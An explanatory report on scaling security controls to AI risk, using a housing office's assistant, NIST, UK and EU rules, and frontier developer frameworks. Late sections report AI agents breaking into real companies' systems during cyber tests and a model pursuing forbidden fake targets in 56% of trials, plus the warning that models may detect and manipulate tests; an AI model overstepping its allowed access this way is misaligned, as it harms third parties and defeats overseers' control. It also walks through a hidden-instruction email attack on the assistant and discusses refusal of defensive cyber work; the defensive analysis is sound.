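The other main objection is that nobody knows v and L well enough, especially for disasters. Suppose an attack could do £1 billion of damage and α is unchanged. The best extra spending is about £216,000 if the attack's chance of success is 1 in 1,000, but zero if it is 1 in 10,000. An organisation that has never suffered such an attack has no record it can use to tell which probability is right.

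Estimates of L are also unstable when a few cases account for most of the damage. Selzer and colleagues found that the average fine on large companies under Article 32 was €9 million, but only €1.1 million without two outliers. The square root reduces the effect of such errors but does not remove it. With the v and α of the housing example, a loss of £1.1 million justifies spending about £135,000, and a loss of £9 million justifies about £571,000.

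Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and they exclude catastrophic losses from the model. They also assume that the organisation is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, and Gordon and Loeb note that the best level of spending rises with an organisation's aversion to risk. This is a reason not to apply the formula to catastrophes, such as an attack that kills dozens of people.

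The model also holds v constant, though attackers change their methods and attacks often come in waves. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to such waves. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that making no extra investment is still the best choice under some conditions, even when the attacker responds to the defender's choices. The paper also shows that quicker repair can shorten the time a system stays compromised without making compromises rarer. Gordon and Loeb's S measures only whether an attack succeeds, so it would not reflect this benefit.

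Minimum standards are a partial answer here too, because an organisation can follow them without estimating anything. For decisions beyond the minimum, the office can try several values of v and L. If the best level of spending on Version C is in the hundreds of thousands of pounds under every plausible combination, the office can conclude that £20,000 is too low without knowing the exact figure.

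### How two laws treat cost

If the office is in the UK, the UK GDPR applies to the tenants' files. *Article 32 Security of processing* requires organisations to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing measures, they take into account the state of the art, "the costs of implementation", the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risk to people's rights and freedoms.

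Both cost and risk count under Article 32, as in the Gordon–Loeb model, but the relevant risk is the risk to people. The office therefore couldn't defend its decision to spend nothing on Version B by showing that it would bear only £150,000 of the loss.

Article 32 contains no formula for weighing cost against risk, and costs can differ greatly between organisations. Selzer and colleagues interviewed 27 organisations about the cost of meeting three sample requirements, which covered confidential email, staff knowledge of the law and physical access to data. For high-risk data, they estimated recurring costs of €516 per employee in an organisation of 5,000 people and €7,800 to €20,100 per employee in an organisation of ten. A small landlord could argue that a measure required of a large landlord is too expensive for a business of its size, although a leak would hurt both landlords' tenants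 equally.

Unlike Article 32, the cybersecurity paragraph of the EU's AI Act doesn't mention cost. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The cybersecurity paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A developer might still argue that an extravagantly expensive safeguard isn't "appropriate", but has less text to rely on than under Article 32. The act defines risk, in the wording given in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. These are the two components of expected loss, and the definition isn't limited to harm to the organisation itself.

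artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply to high-risk systems under the act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The article covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk, largely by their use. A housing office in the EU could therefore rate Version C as high-impact under NIST's method and still find that Article 15 doesn't cover it.

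## Choosing controls to match the rating

The housing office has a high rating for Version C and a budget of about £607,000, but it still has to decide who may log in, what the assistant may change and who checks its work. Under NIST's method for US agencies, an organisation takes a ready-made set of controls for the impact level, adjusts it for the type of system, and then fits the result to its own deployment.

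### From a level to a list

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, grouped into 20 families such as access control and incident response. Each control has a code. AC-06, for example, is least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access their work requires. Some controls have enhancements, which are numbered in brackets. SC-07 protects the boundary between a system and the networks outside it, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop data from leaking across that boundary.

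A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls from the catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains one security baseline for each impact level, so the office would start from the low baseline for Version A, the moderate one for Version B and the high one for Version C. It also contains a single privacy baseline for systems at every level. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from the catalogue, and other organisations can choose to use the baselines.

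An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system or setting. Its writers can add controls, reword them, explain how they apply, or fill in values the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST's *Overlay Overview* presents overlays partly as a way for a community to agree on a common starting point. Without an overlay, every housing office with an AI assistant would have to decide for itself what least privilege means for a language model.

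Tailoring fits the controls to one deployment. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, this usually includes identifying controls that the organisation inherits from someone else, dropping those that don't apply, and choosing substitutes for those it can't use. The housing office would inherit the locks on the data centre from its cloud provider. It could drop controls on model training, because it doesn't train models. It can't restrict incoming email to trusted senders, so it needs a substitute, such as tighter limits on what the assistant may do after reading an email.

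Tailoring can also correct for how crude the single impact level is. Version C is high-impact only because of integrity, but it still gets the whole high baseline, including controls that serve only confidentiality. The office might reasonably trim those controls and spend the money on its payment tool.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI. In NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it argues that the catalogue already provides a common foundation, because the security of an AI system depends heavily on the ordinary computers and networks it runs on. The project's main page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives five proposed use cases:

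- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which classifies cases or forecasts outcomes from past data
- using a single AI agent, which takes actions with limited human supervision
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

In October 2026, NIST changed "Securing AI Systems" in the project's name to "Super Intelligence Systems" because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

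Versions A and B belong under NIST's generative AI overlay, while Version C is closer to the single-agent overlay. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST's concept paper gives the example of an office copilot that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. NIST lets organisations combine overlays, so Version C could use both.

The predictive overlay is the furthest along. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of it for discussion at a workshop. The outline covers two business workflows: predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job applicants' CVs. It explains eleven controls as examples and lists almost 50 more as candidates. For each of the eleven, NIST notes whether the moderate baseline already includes it, when in the system's life it applies, how to tailor it and which known attacks it addresses.

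Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, including least privilege. NIST adds that least privilege also covers machine identities such as AI agents, and suggests giving each service an unshared account with access only to specific datasets. An office that applied least privilege only to its staff might have let the assistant use an administrator's account.

The other six are not in the moderate baseline, and one of them is SC-07(10), the enhancement against data leaks. Version B is a moderate-impact system that could leak a tenant's income through the address of a web image. An office that stopped at the moderate baseline would have missed SC-07(10). The outline deals with leaks of models and training data, so the generative overlay would have to extend the guidance to case files.

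NIST leaves a great deal to the user in these examples. It keeps the wording of all eleven requirements and, for ten of them, adds only explanatory discussion. For the eleventh, vulnerability scanning, it also fills in a blank in the requirement, so that organisations scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals they choose.

Some of the guidance would also transfer badly to the housing assistant. For one control, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers identify SQL injection. This may work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format, but not for emails to a language model, for the reasons David C gave.

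The series also assumes that a system is moderate-impact and already has the moderate baseline in place, though NIST says it will revisit this. Only Version B fits that assumption. For Version C, the office would have to add the AI controls to a high baseline and decide for itself whether a high-impact agent needs stronger forms of them.

The office may have to wait for the agent overlay, which it needs most. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use case early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it promised drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, scheduled the agent overlay last, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. But the project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than that outline. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate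 them, with comments open until 18 December. The office could use the report to list threats, but it isn't an overlay.

### What the UK code fixes and what it leaves open

The UK government's code of practice, by contrast, has no impact levels. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and each provision uses "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so even its requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. The government wrote it as the basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and plans to update the code to match that standard.

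The housing office would be a "system operator", the code's term for an organisation that deploys an AI system. The table lists some of the provisions that would apply to it.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grant only what the system's function needs, and assess the risk | |
| Human oversight | If oversight is a risk control, build and maintain technical measures that make it work | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
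| Logging | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Testing | Test before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Make sure the system can return to a known good state |

An office could meet all of these requirements even if nobody read its logs and the person who built the assistant also tested it. Much of the real protection therefore comes from the recommendations.

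The code also lets operators weigh several considerations when choosing controls, including the cost of implementation "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". That tolerance is the organisation's own, so the code, like the Gordon–Loeb model, lets an office leave its tenants' losses out of the calculation.

NIST's baselines are better for deciding how much more Version C needs than Version A, because the starting list of controls grows with the impact level. The UK code is more useful as a common minimum that already addresses AI. An office could sensibly use both but would still have to write most of the specific settings itself.

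### Controls for the three versions

The next table is one possible result for the housing office. Each version keeps the controls of the one before it.

| | Version A | Version B adds | Version C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each clerk logs in with a personal account and a second factor | Only clerks who handle cases can use the assistant, with their own rights to files | The assistant has its own account for email and payments, with no administrator rights |
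| Data | Clerks enter no personal details, and only named staff can edit the guidance | One tenant's file per session, no web images, and no bank account number in letters except the office's own | Software strips hidden text from emails and marks them as untrusted |
| Tool permissions | Search the guidance | Read case files | Change listed fields and request refunds to the bank account on file, within daily limits |
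| Human approval | A clerk reads and sends every letter | The clerk checks names and sums against the file | A clerk approves every refund above £200 |
| Logging | Logins, requests and changes of settings | Every file that the assistant opens, and for which clerk | Every action, with the email that led to it, in a log that the assistant can't alter |
| Testing | Compare sample letters with the guidance | Plant instructions in a fake tenant's file | Independent testers attack a copy of the system by email |
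| Recovery | Clerks write letters by hand, and the IT staff keep old copies of the guidance | Staff can cut off file access and have a plan for informing tenants | Staff can stop all payments at once, restore records and ask the bank to recall money |

Version A's main risks are a wrong letter and a stolen password. A clerk reads each letter anyway, so the extra work is small.

The new risk in Version B is a leak, and several of the additions limit its size. If the assistant can open only one tenant's file in a session, an instruction hidden in that tenant's old letter can't reach the other 7,999 households' files. Switching off web images also removes the instruction's easiest way of sending data out. The rule about account numbers is meant to stop letters that direct a tenant's arrears to a thief. Software that compares each account number with the office's own would catch a wrong digit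 that a tired clerk might miss. If there is still a leak, the office can use the log of opened files to see whom to inform.

In Version C, strangers can write to the assistant, and it can act on what they write. The added controls mostly limit its actions. Daily limits matter because an attacker who knew about the approval rule's £200 threshold could ask for a long series of £199 refunds. If the office also limits unapproved refunds to £1,000 a day in total, the sixth such request that day goes to a clerk.

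Recovery also has to be faster in Version C. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The daily limits help because they apply even when nobody is monitoring the system. NIST plans to update its incident-response guidance for AI and to examine how logging should change.

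### One payment request, step by step

Suppose a thief writes to the office posing as a real tenant. He claims to have moved out on Friday and asks for the £900 deposit to be paid into a new bank account. His message also contains an instruction, hidden in white text, to change the tenant's bank details and treat the refund as already approved.

1. The mail software strips out the hidden text and checks whether the email comes from the address on file. Suppose the thief has got into the tenant's real mailbox and has repeated his instruction in ordinary-looking words, so both checks fail to stop him.
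2. The software opens a session with this one tenant's file. The assistant can't read anyone else's.
3. The model reads the email and, in the worst case, obeys it. It tries to change the bank details. The database refuses, because the assistant's account has no permission to alter that field, and the log records the attempt and alerts a member of staff.
4. The assistant requests the refund. The payment tool accepts only a tenant number and an amount, so the model has nowhere to enter the thief's account number. Software checks that the office holds a deposit of that size and hasn't already refunded it.
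5. The amount exceeds £200, so the request goes to a clerk. Her screen takes its facts directly from the office's records, without the assistant's summary. It shows the bank account on file, the failed attempt to change it, and the fact that nobody has returned the keys.
6. The clerk phones the tenant on the number in the file and learns that she hasn't moved. She rejects the request and reports the email.

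If the clerk had approved the refund by mistake, the money would have gone to the tenant's own account. The office would have had an awkward conversation with her but would probably have got its £900 back.

Only the checks in the first step depend on recognising a suspicious email. The later ones work even if the model does exactly what the thief wants, and David C advises designers to plan for that case. But they work only if the permissions are right. If the assistant could change phone numbers, the thief could send one email asking for a new phone number on the file and another a week later asking for the refund. The clerk would then phone the thief. So the office has to leave phone numbers, email addresses and bank details off the list of fields the assistant may change.

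The approval step can also become less effective over time. If three of 1,600 refund requests in a year are fraudulent, a clerk sees more than 500 honest requests for each fraud, and she may start to approve them without looking. The UK code's requirement for technical measures that support human oversight is useful here. For example, a screen that highlights the failed change of bank details gives her a reason to check that request more carefully.

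### What the controls cost in usefulness

An honest tenant who has changed banks has to go through the same procedure. She waits for a phone call before she gets her deposit, although the assistant could have paid it within a minute.

Some invented figures show how such burdens add up. Suppose the office handles 60,000 emails and 1,600 refunds a year, with every refund over £200. Without the extra controls, the assistant would save clerks two minutes per email and ten minutes per refund, or about 2,267 hours a year. Suppose also that 15% of departing tenants have a new bank account and the filter stops 2% of honest emails.

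| Control | Extra work in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of refunds | 1,600 refunds at 4 minutes | 107 |
| Phone calls about new bank accounts | 240 calls at 15 minutes | 60 |
| Checks of wrongly stopped emails | 1,200 emails at 3 minutes | 60 |
| Total | | 227 |

The controls use up a tenth of the time saved, which seems reasonable for a high-impact system, but the burden is very uneven across tasks. The assistant saves 267 hours on refunds, and the approvals and phone calls take up 167 of those hours. At £30 an hour, the remaining 100 hours are worth £3,000 a year. The theft of four average deposits would cancel out that saving, even before the office paid for testing. With these figures, the office would probably do better to let the assistant read email and fill in a refund form that a clerk submits.

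The calculation leaves out the value to tenants of faster refunds, which may be considerable when someone needs the money for her next deposit. It also leaves out the harm from delaying the 23 or so emails a week that the filter would wrongly stop, one of which might report a burst pipe. The office should send stopped emails to a clerk straight away instead of leaving them in a quarantine folder.

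A stricter filter is a poor substitute for tight permissions. If a filter catches 95% of attacks, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming that each attempt is independent:

> 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of malicious emails but also stops 6% of honest ones. The attacker's chance of success falls to 18%, and the clerks spend another 120 hours a year on false alarms. If he sends 100 emails, his chance rises back to about 63%. The ban on changing bank details takes only 60 hours of phone calls, and repeated attempts don't weaken it.

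The office can measure these drawbacks before it adopts the controls. It could run 200 past requests through a copy of Version C with and without the controls, and count how many the assistant completes correctly and how long the clerks spend. It should then add attacks to the same requests and count how many succeed. Both tests are necessary because an assistant that refuses every request would have a perfect security score. Even if none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be about 3%, because a rate that high would produce no successes in 100 attempts about 5% of the time. A real attacker may also think of something the testers didn't.

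### Whether proportionality excuses weak protection

An organisation that wants to do little can find a justification at every step. It can rate the system low, then drop controls as inapplicable or too expensive. NIST accepts an organisation's own constraints as a legitimate reason for tailoring controls, and a shortage of money is a constraint. No law makes NIST's privacy baseline compulsory, even for federal agencies. The AI overlays will also be optional, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as apply to them.

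Defenders of proportionality can reply that some controls apply at every level. Federal agencies must still have some controls under NIST's low baseline. For both Version A and Version C, the UK code requires logs, testing before deployment and a tested recovery plan.

The reply is right about organisations that would otherwise do nothing. It is less convincing about organisations that do the minimum badly, because the minimum is worded so loosely that a log kept for only a week would meet it. Meeting a common minimum also doesn't show that Version C has the additional controls its rating calls for, which is the more serious problem.

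Requiring the strongest controls everywhere would remove the excuse but create a new security problem. If clerks needed a second signature for every letter about parking, some would probably start using a public chatbot on their phones, where the office has no controls.

A better safeguard is to make weak choices visible inside the organisation. The office can record why it dropped each control from the baseline and what change would bring the control back. The entry for Version B might read: "No limit on refunds, because the assistant can't make them. Add one before connecting any payment tool." That entry will be on file when someone in the IT department proposes the payment tool in June, but it helps only if the person who approves new connections has to read the file first. Ideally, that person doesn't run the budget that pays for the controls.

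## How model developers tie security to model capability

The housing office could rate its assistant because it knew what the assistant was for. The company that trained the underlying model can't rate it the same way, because the same model might draft letters about leaking taps for the office, look for security holes in a bank's software, and help a criminal break into the bank. Customers also find new uses after release, and few tell the developer in advance.

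Frontier developers therefore rate a model by its capabilities. They test how much it could help someone who wants to cause serious harm, and how much harm it could do through its own actions. Like NIST's impact level, the resulting rating reflects how severe the consequences could be without accounting for how likely they are.

The rating also has to account for theft. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, studied how developers could protect model weights. A thief who has copied the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Filters, account bans and monitoring wouldn't restrain the thief, because they run on the developer's machines, and nobody can recall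 the file he has copied. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
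| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The best-resourced states in their top-priority operations |

Each level also covers the attackers in the rows above it. To assign controls to levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover of the building. It then asked experts to rate how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. As a rule, controls against a method start at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods are probably infeasible for attackers in the first three rows but feasible for states, so a developer needs defences against those eight only if it aims for SL4 or SL5.

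The evidence for the upper levels is weaker. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and many told RAND that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a developer could reach SL5 and still sell a criminal access to its model through the normal interface.

### From a capability finding to a security duty

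RAND's levels describe protection, but developers must still decide how much each model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases this on whether a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) calls this framework the foundation of its approach and has included the relevant parts in its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, pairs each capability threshold with the protections the company plans. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and the protections for each.

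| Framework | Finding about the model | What the developer undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High capability | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | Could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep protections at least as strong as its current "ASL-3" set |
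| Anthropic | Could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind | Extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use |
| Anthropic | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious research on security, central logs of all critical development work, and better testing of safeguards |
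| EU Code | Reaches a risk tier that the developer has defined | Apply the protections for that tier and reassess until the risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists the security controls that the company planned in October 2024 for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). No employee would have standing access to the model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get approval, and the access would be temporary. The company also planned to place fake weights to detect intruders.

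Anthropic's policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. For both novel weapons and automated research, these would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Its firmest promises to delay a model therefore apply only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model.

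Anthropic's security depends partly on what its competitors do. One argument for this is that a stolen model adds less danger if the thief could have stolen an equally capable one elsewhere. But every developer could make the same argument by pointing to the others. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, to approve any risk report in which this reasoning plays a major role. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November.

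The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would concern only 5 to 15 companies. Under its proportionality principle, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from these models, "should be proportionate to the risks", as should the detail in a developer's documentation and reports. The Code also includes a precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, so a developer shouldn't treat its uncertainty as a reason for light controls.

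Each company that signs the Code sets a security goal that names the kinds of attackers its protections against theft and unauthorised access should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. It must also take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. RAND's SL3 is the closest match to the attackers that every goal must include. The goal must cover states only if the company expects them to attack, but it would be hard for a frontier developer to claim that it doesn't expect this.

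### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened its controls during development, without waiting for proof. It introduced isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began using automated monitors to check the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra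 that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

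For release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while Sol refused 59%. A patient attacker can still keep trying. Among its other protections, OpenAI uses separate programs that look for abuse, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and monitors that can stop a task.

OpenAI warned that these layers of checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no apparent link to security. Suppose the housing office ran Version C on Astra through OpenAI's programming interface. If a monitor wrongly flagged a refund request as unauthorised activity, the task would stop, and the tenant would wait until a clerk noticed.

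### Why vetted users get different access

Someone who asks a model for a working attack on a piece of software may be its owner, who wants to check that a repair holds, or a thief, and the same answer would help either one. A model developer that refuses all such requests therefore also hinders the people who fix flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

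OpenAI vets users through a programme called Daybreak. It considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen other people's security. In the first of two tiers, Daybreak Blue, several general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red, normally open only to organisations, extends this to more capable models and adds specialised cyber models. Customers in both tiers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass the access on to their own customers.

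On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then expand access through Blue. The expansion took longer than the announcement suggested. In late November, OpenAI still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers and said it was working on extending them to Blue users. By 30 November, Blue users could also get reduced refusals, but only inside organisations with Red approval. Everyone else who could use Astra got the standard safeguards.

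Giving users different levels of access can be proportionate because the expected loss differs. Suppose 2% of strangers who ask for a working attack intend to use it, but only 0.02% of vetted customers do. The possible damage is the same, but the expected loss from each answer is a hundred times smaller for vetted customers. The benefit is probably greater too, since they are more likely to use the answer to fix something. Vetting also lets a developer include use in the rating again, because it can ask a customer such as a bank what it plans to do with the model, which it can't predict for millions of strangers.

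Reduced refusals also make every approved account worth stealing. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports 2,000 approved organisations. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an account to an attacker in a given year, the chance of at least one such loss that year would be about 86%. This may be why individuals need a physical security key to join, and why customers have to switch on the reduced refusals before they apply to a request.

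### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. Outside investigators have since examined the breach.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Claude models had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to and accessed real companies' systems without authorisation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured evaluations, dating back to April.

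A test has no customers and usually no real data, so a rating based on use would rank its risk as low. But a test of dangerous abilities gives a capable model tools and instructions to attack something. Testers may also switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, to find out what it could do without them. The test environment's containment then has to make up for the missing safeguards. In these cases, the containment was too weak for the models' abilities.

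OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring did not cover every training run or other use in which a model had tools. OpenAI was matching controls to risk, as the proportionality rule requires, but it misjudged where the risk was. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which would mean that an ordinary customer's session was better protected than a test of hacking ability.

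The thresholds didn't cover this problem well either. OpenAI's explicit rule about reducing risk during development applies only at the Critical level. Anthropic has a threshold for models that might act against their developer's wishes, but it concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, which is far more serious than break-ins at three companies. RAND's levels address people trying to get the weights, rather than models getting out as they did in these incidents.

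OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It now requires stronger isolation for code that models write, and has arranged its networks so that one compromised component should not be enough to open a path to the internet. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

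OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Using that much would have been hard to justify under the company's earlier view of the risk.

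The company also tested whether its models would repeat the behaviour by giving them very hard tasks in a simulated environment, with fake targets nearby that they were not supposed to touch. Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the fake targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is a poor reason to relax the isolation, because Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

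### Developers who set their own thresholds

A sceptic can object that developers wrote the thresholds on which all these duties depend, applied them to their own models, and can rewrite them. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the early versions, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with the more conditional promises now in force.

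Some of Anthropic's policy changes came at convenient times. In May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, though it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later, then revised the definition of the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, overall progress must speed up for a model to cross the threshold, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

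A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When Astra came close to the Critical threshold, the company had to work out within weeks what safeguards would be sufficient, and then judged its own to be sufficient.

The developers reply that evidence and threats change. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". Anthropic gives a reason for each of the changes above. It thought people who got around a public model's safeguards were a bigger danger than the few employees who might be able to steal a model. It also sees a strong argument that if progress is steady despite help from AI, the trend will continue without accelerating.

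If OpenAI had tied its threshold permanently to the benchmark on which Astra scored perfectly, it would have been relying on a test whose answers the model might have memorised. Revisions can also tighten the rules as well as loosen them. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's changes after July took time and computing power.

This is a good argument for revising thresholds, but a weaker one for letting a company that wants to release the model revise them. A developer has little to gain by inventing a reason to tighten its rules, so a looser rule deserves more suspicion, even if the stated reason is plausible, and especially when a model is already close to the old threshold. The EU Code at least requires signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks. Developers could go further and apply a looser threshold only to models they have not yet begun testing.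 Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

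## What attackers gain from knowing the configuration

A council that keeps its technical details private "for security reasons" is relying on secrecy to protect its system, an approach cryptographers have distrusted since the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for secure military communication. Under the one now named after him, a system must not depend on secrecy and should cause its owner no trouble if the enemy obtains it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key should be kept from the enemy, because the owner can replace it.

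Relying on secrecy as a system's main protection is therefore a mistake, known as security by obscurity. Secrecy can still help, though people often treat the case against relying on it as a case against using it at all. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that relying on secrecy is dangerous but reject the idea that it is useless. If a designer builds in the best available protections and keeps them secret, an attacker may have to spend time working out how the system operates before he can look for a flaw. In Version C, where the possible loss is £10 million, secrecy that lowered the chance of a successful attack by just one percentage point would be worth £100,000.

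The housing office can test how much it relies on secrecy by assuming that the thief has read its manual. The man who wrote to Version C posing as a former tenant would learn how the mail software looks for hidden text, and he could write his email to get past it. He would also learn that the assistant can't change bank details, but knowing this wouldn't let him change them. The clerk's phone call would still stop him, provided that the assistant can't change phone numbers either. Of these controls, only the mail filter relies even partly on secrecy.

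### Why a hidden design gets weaker

Hall and colleagues object to secrecy mainly because of its effect on the people who build and maintain the system. Hiding the design leaves its flaws in place and keeps away some of the people who would have reported them. When NIST chooses new encryption methods, it requires a full public description of each candidate so that specialists around the world can try to break it before anyone relies on it. Companies then use the chosen methods in products whose wider design may stay secret.

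Other designers also learn from published attacks what to avoid. If a developer discloses what a system does not protect against, customers know where not to use it and can plan for the remaining failures.

Hall and colleagues illustrate this with anonymisation, the removal of names and other identifying details from personal data. Organisations once posted "anonymised" census records, Netflix viewing histories and student data online. Some experts had doubts, but organisations became more careful only after researchers publicly showed how to re-identify people. This work also led other researchers to develop mathematical ways of measuring such risks. It did not help the people in the datasets already published, because nobody could take the data back.

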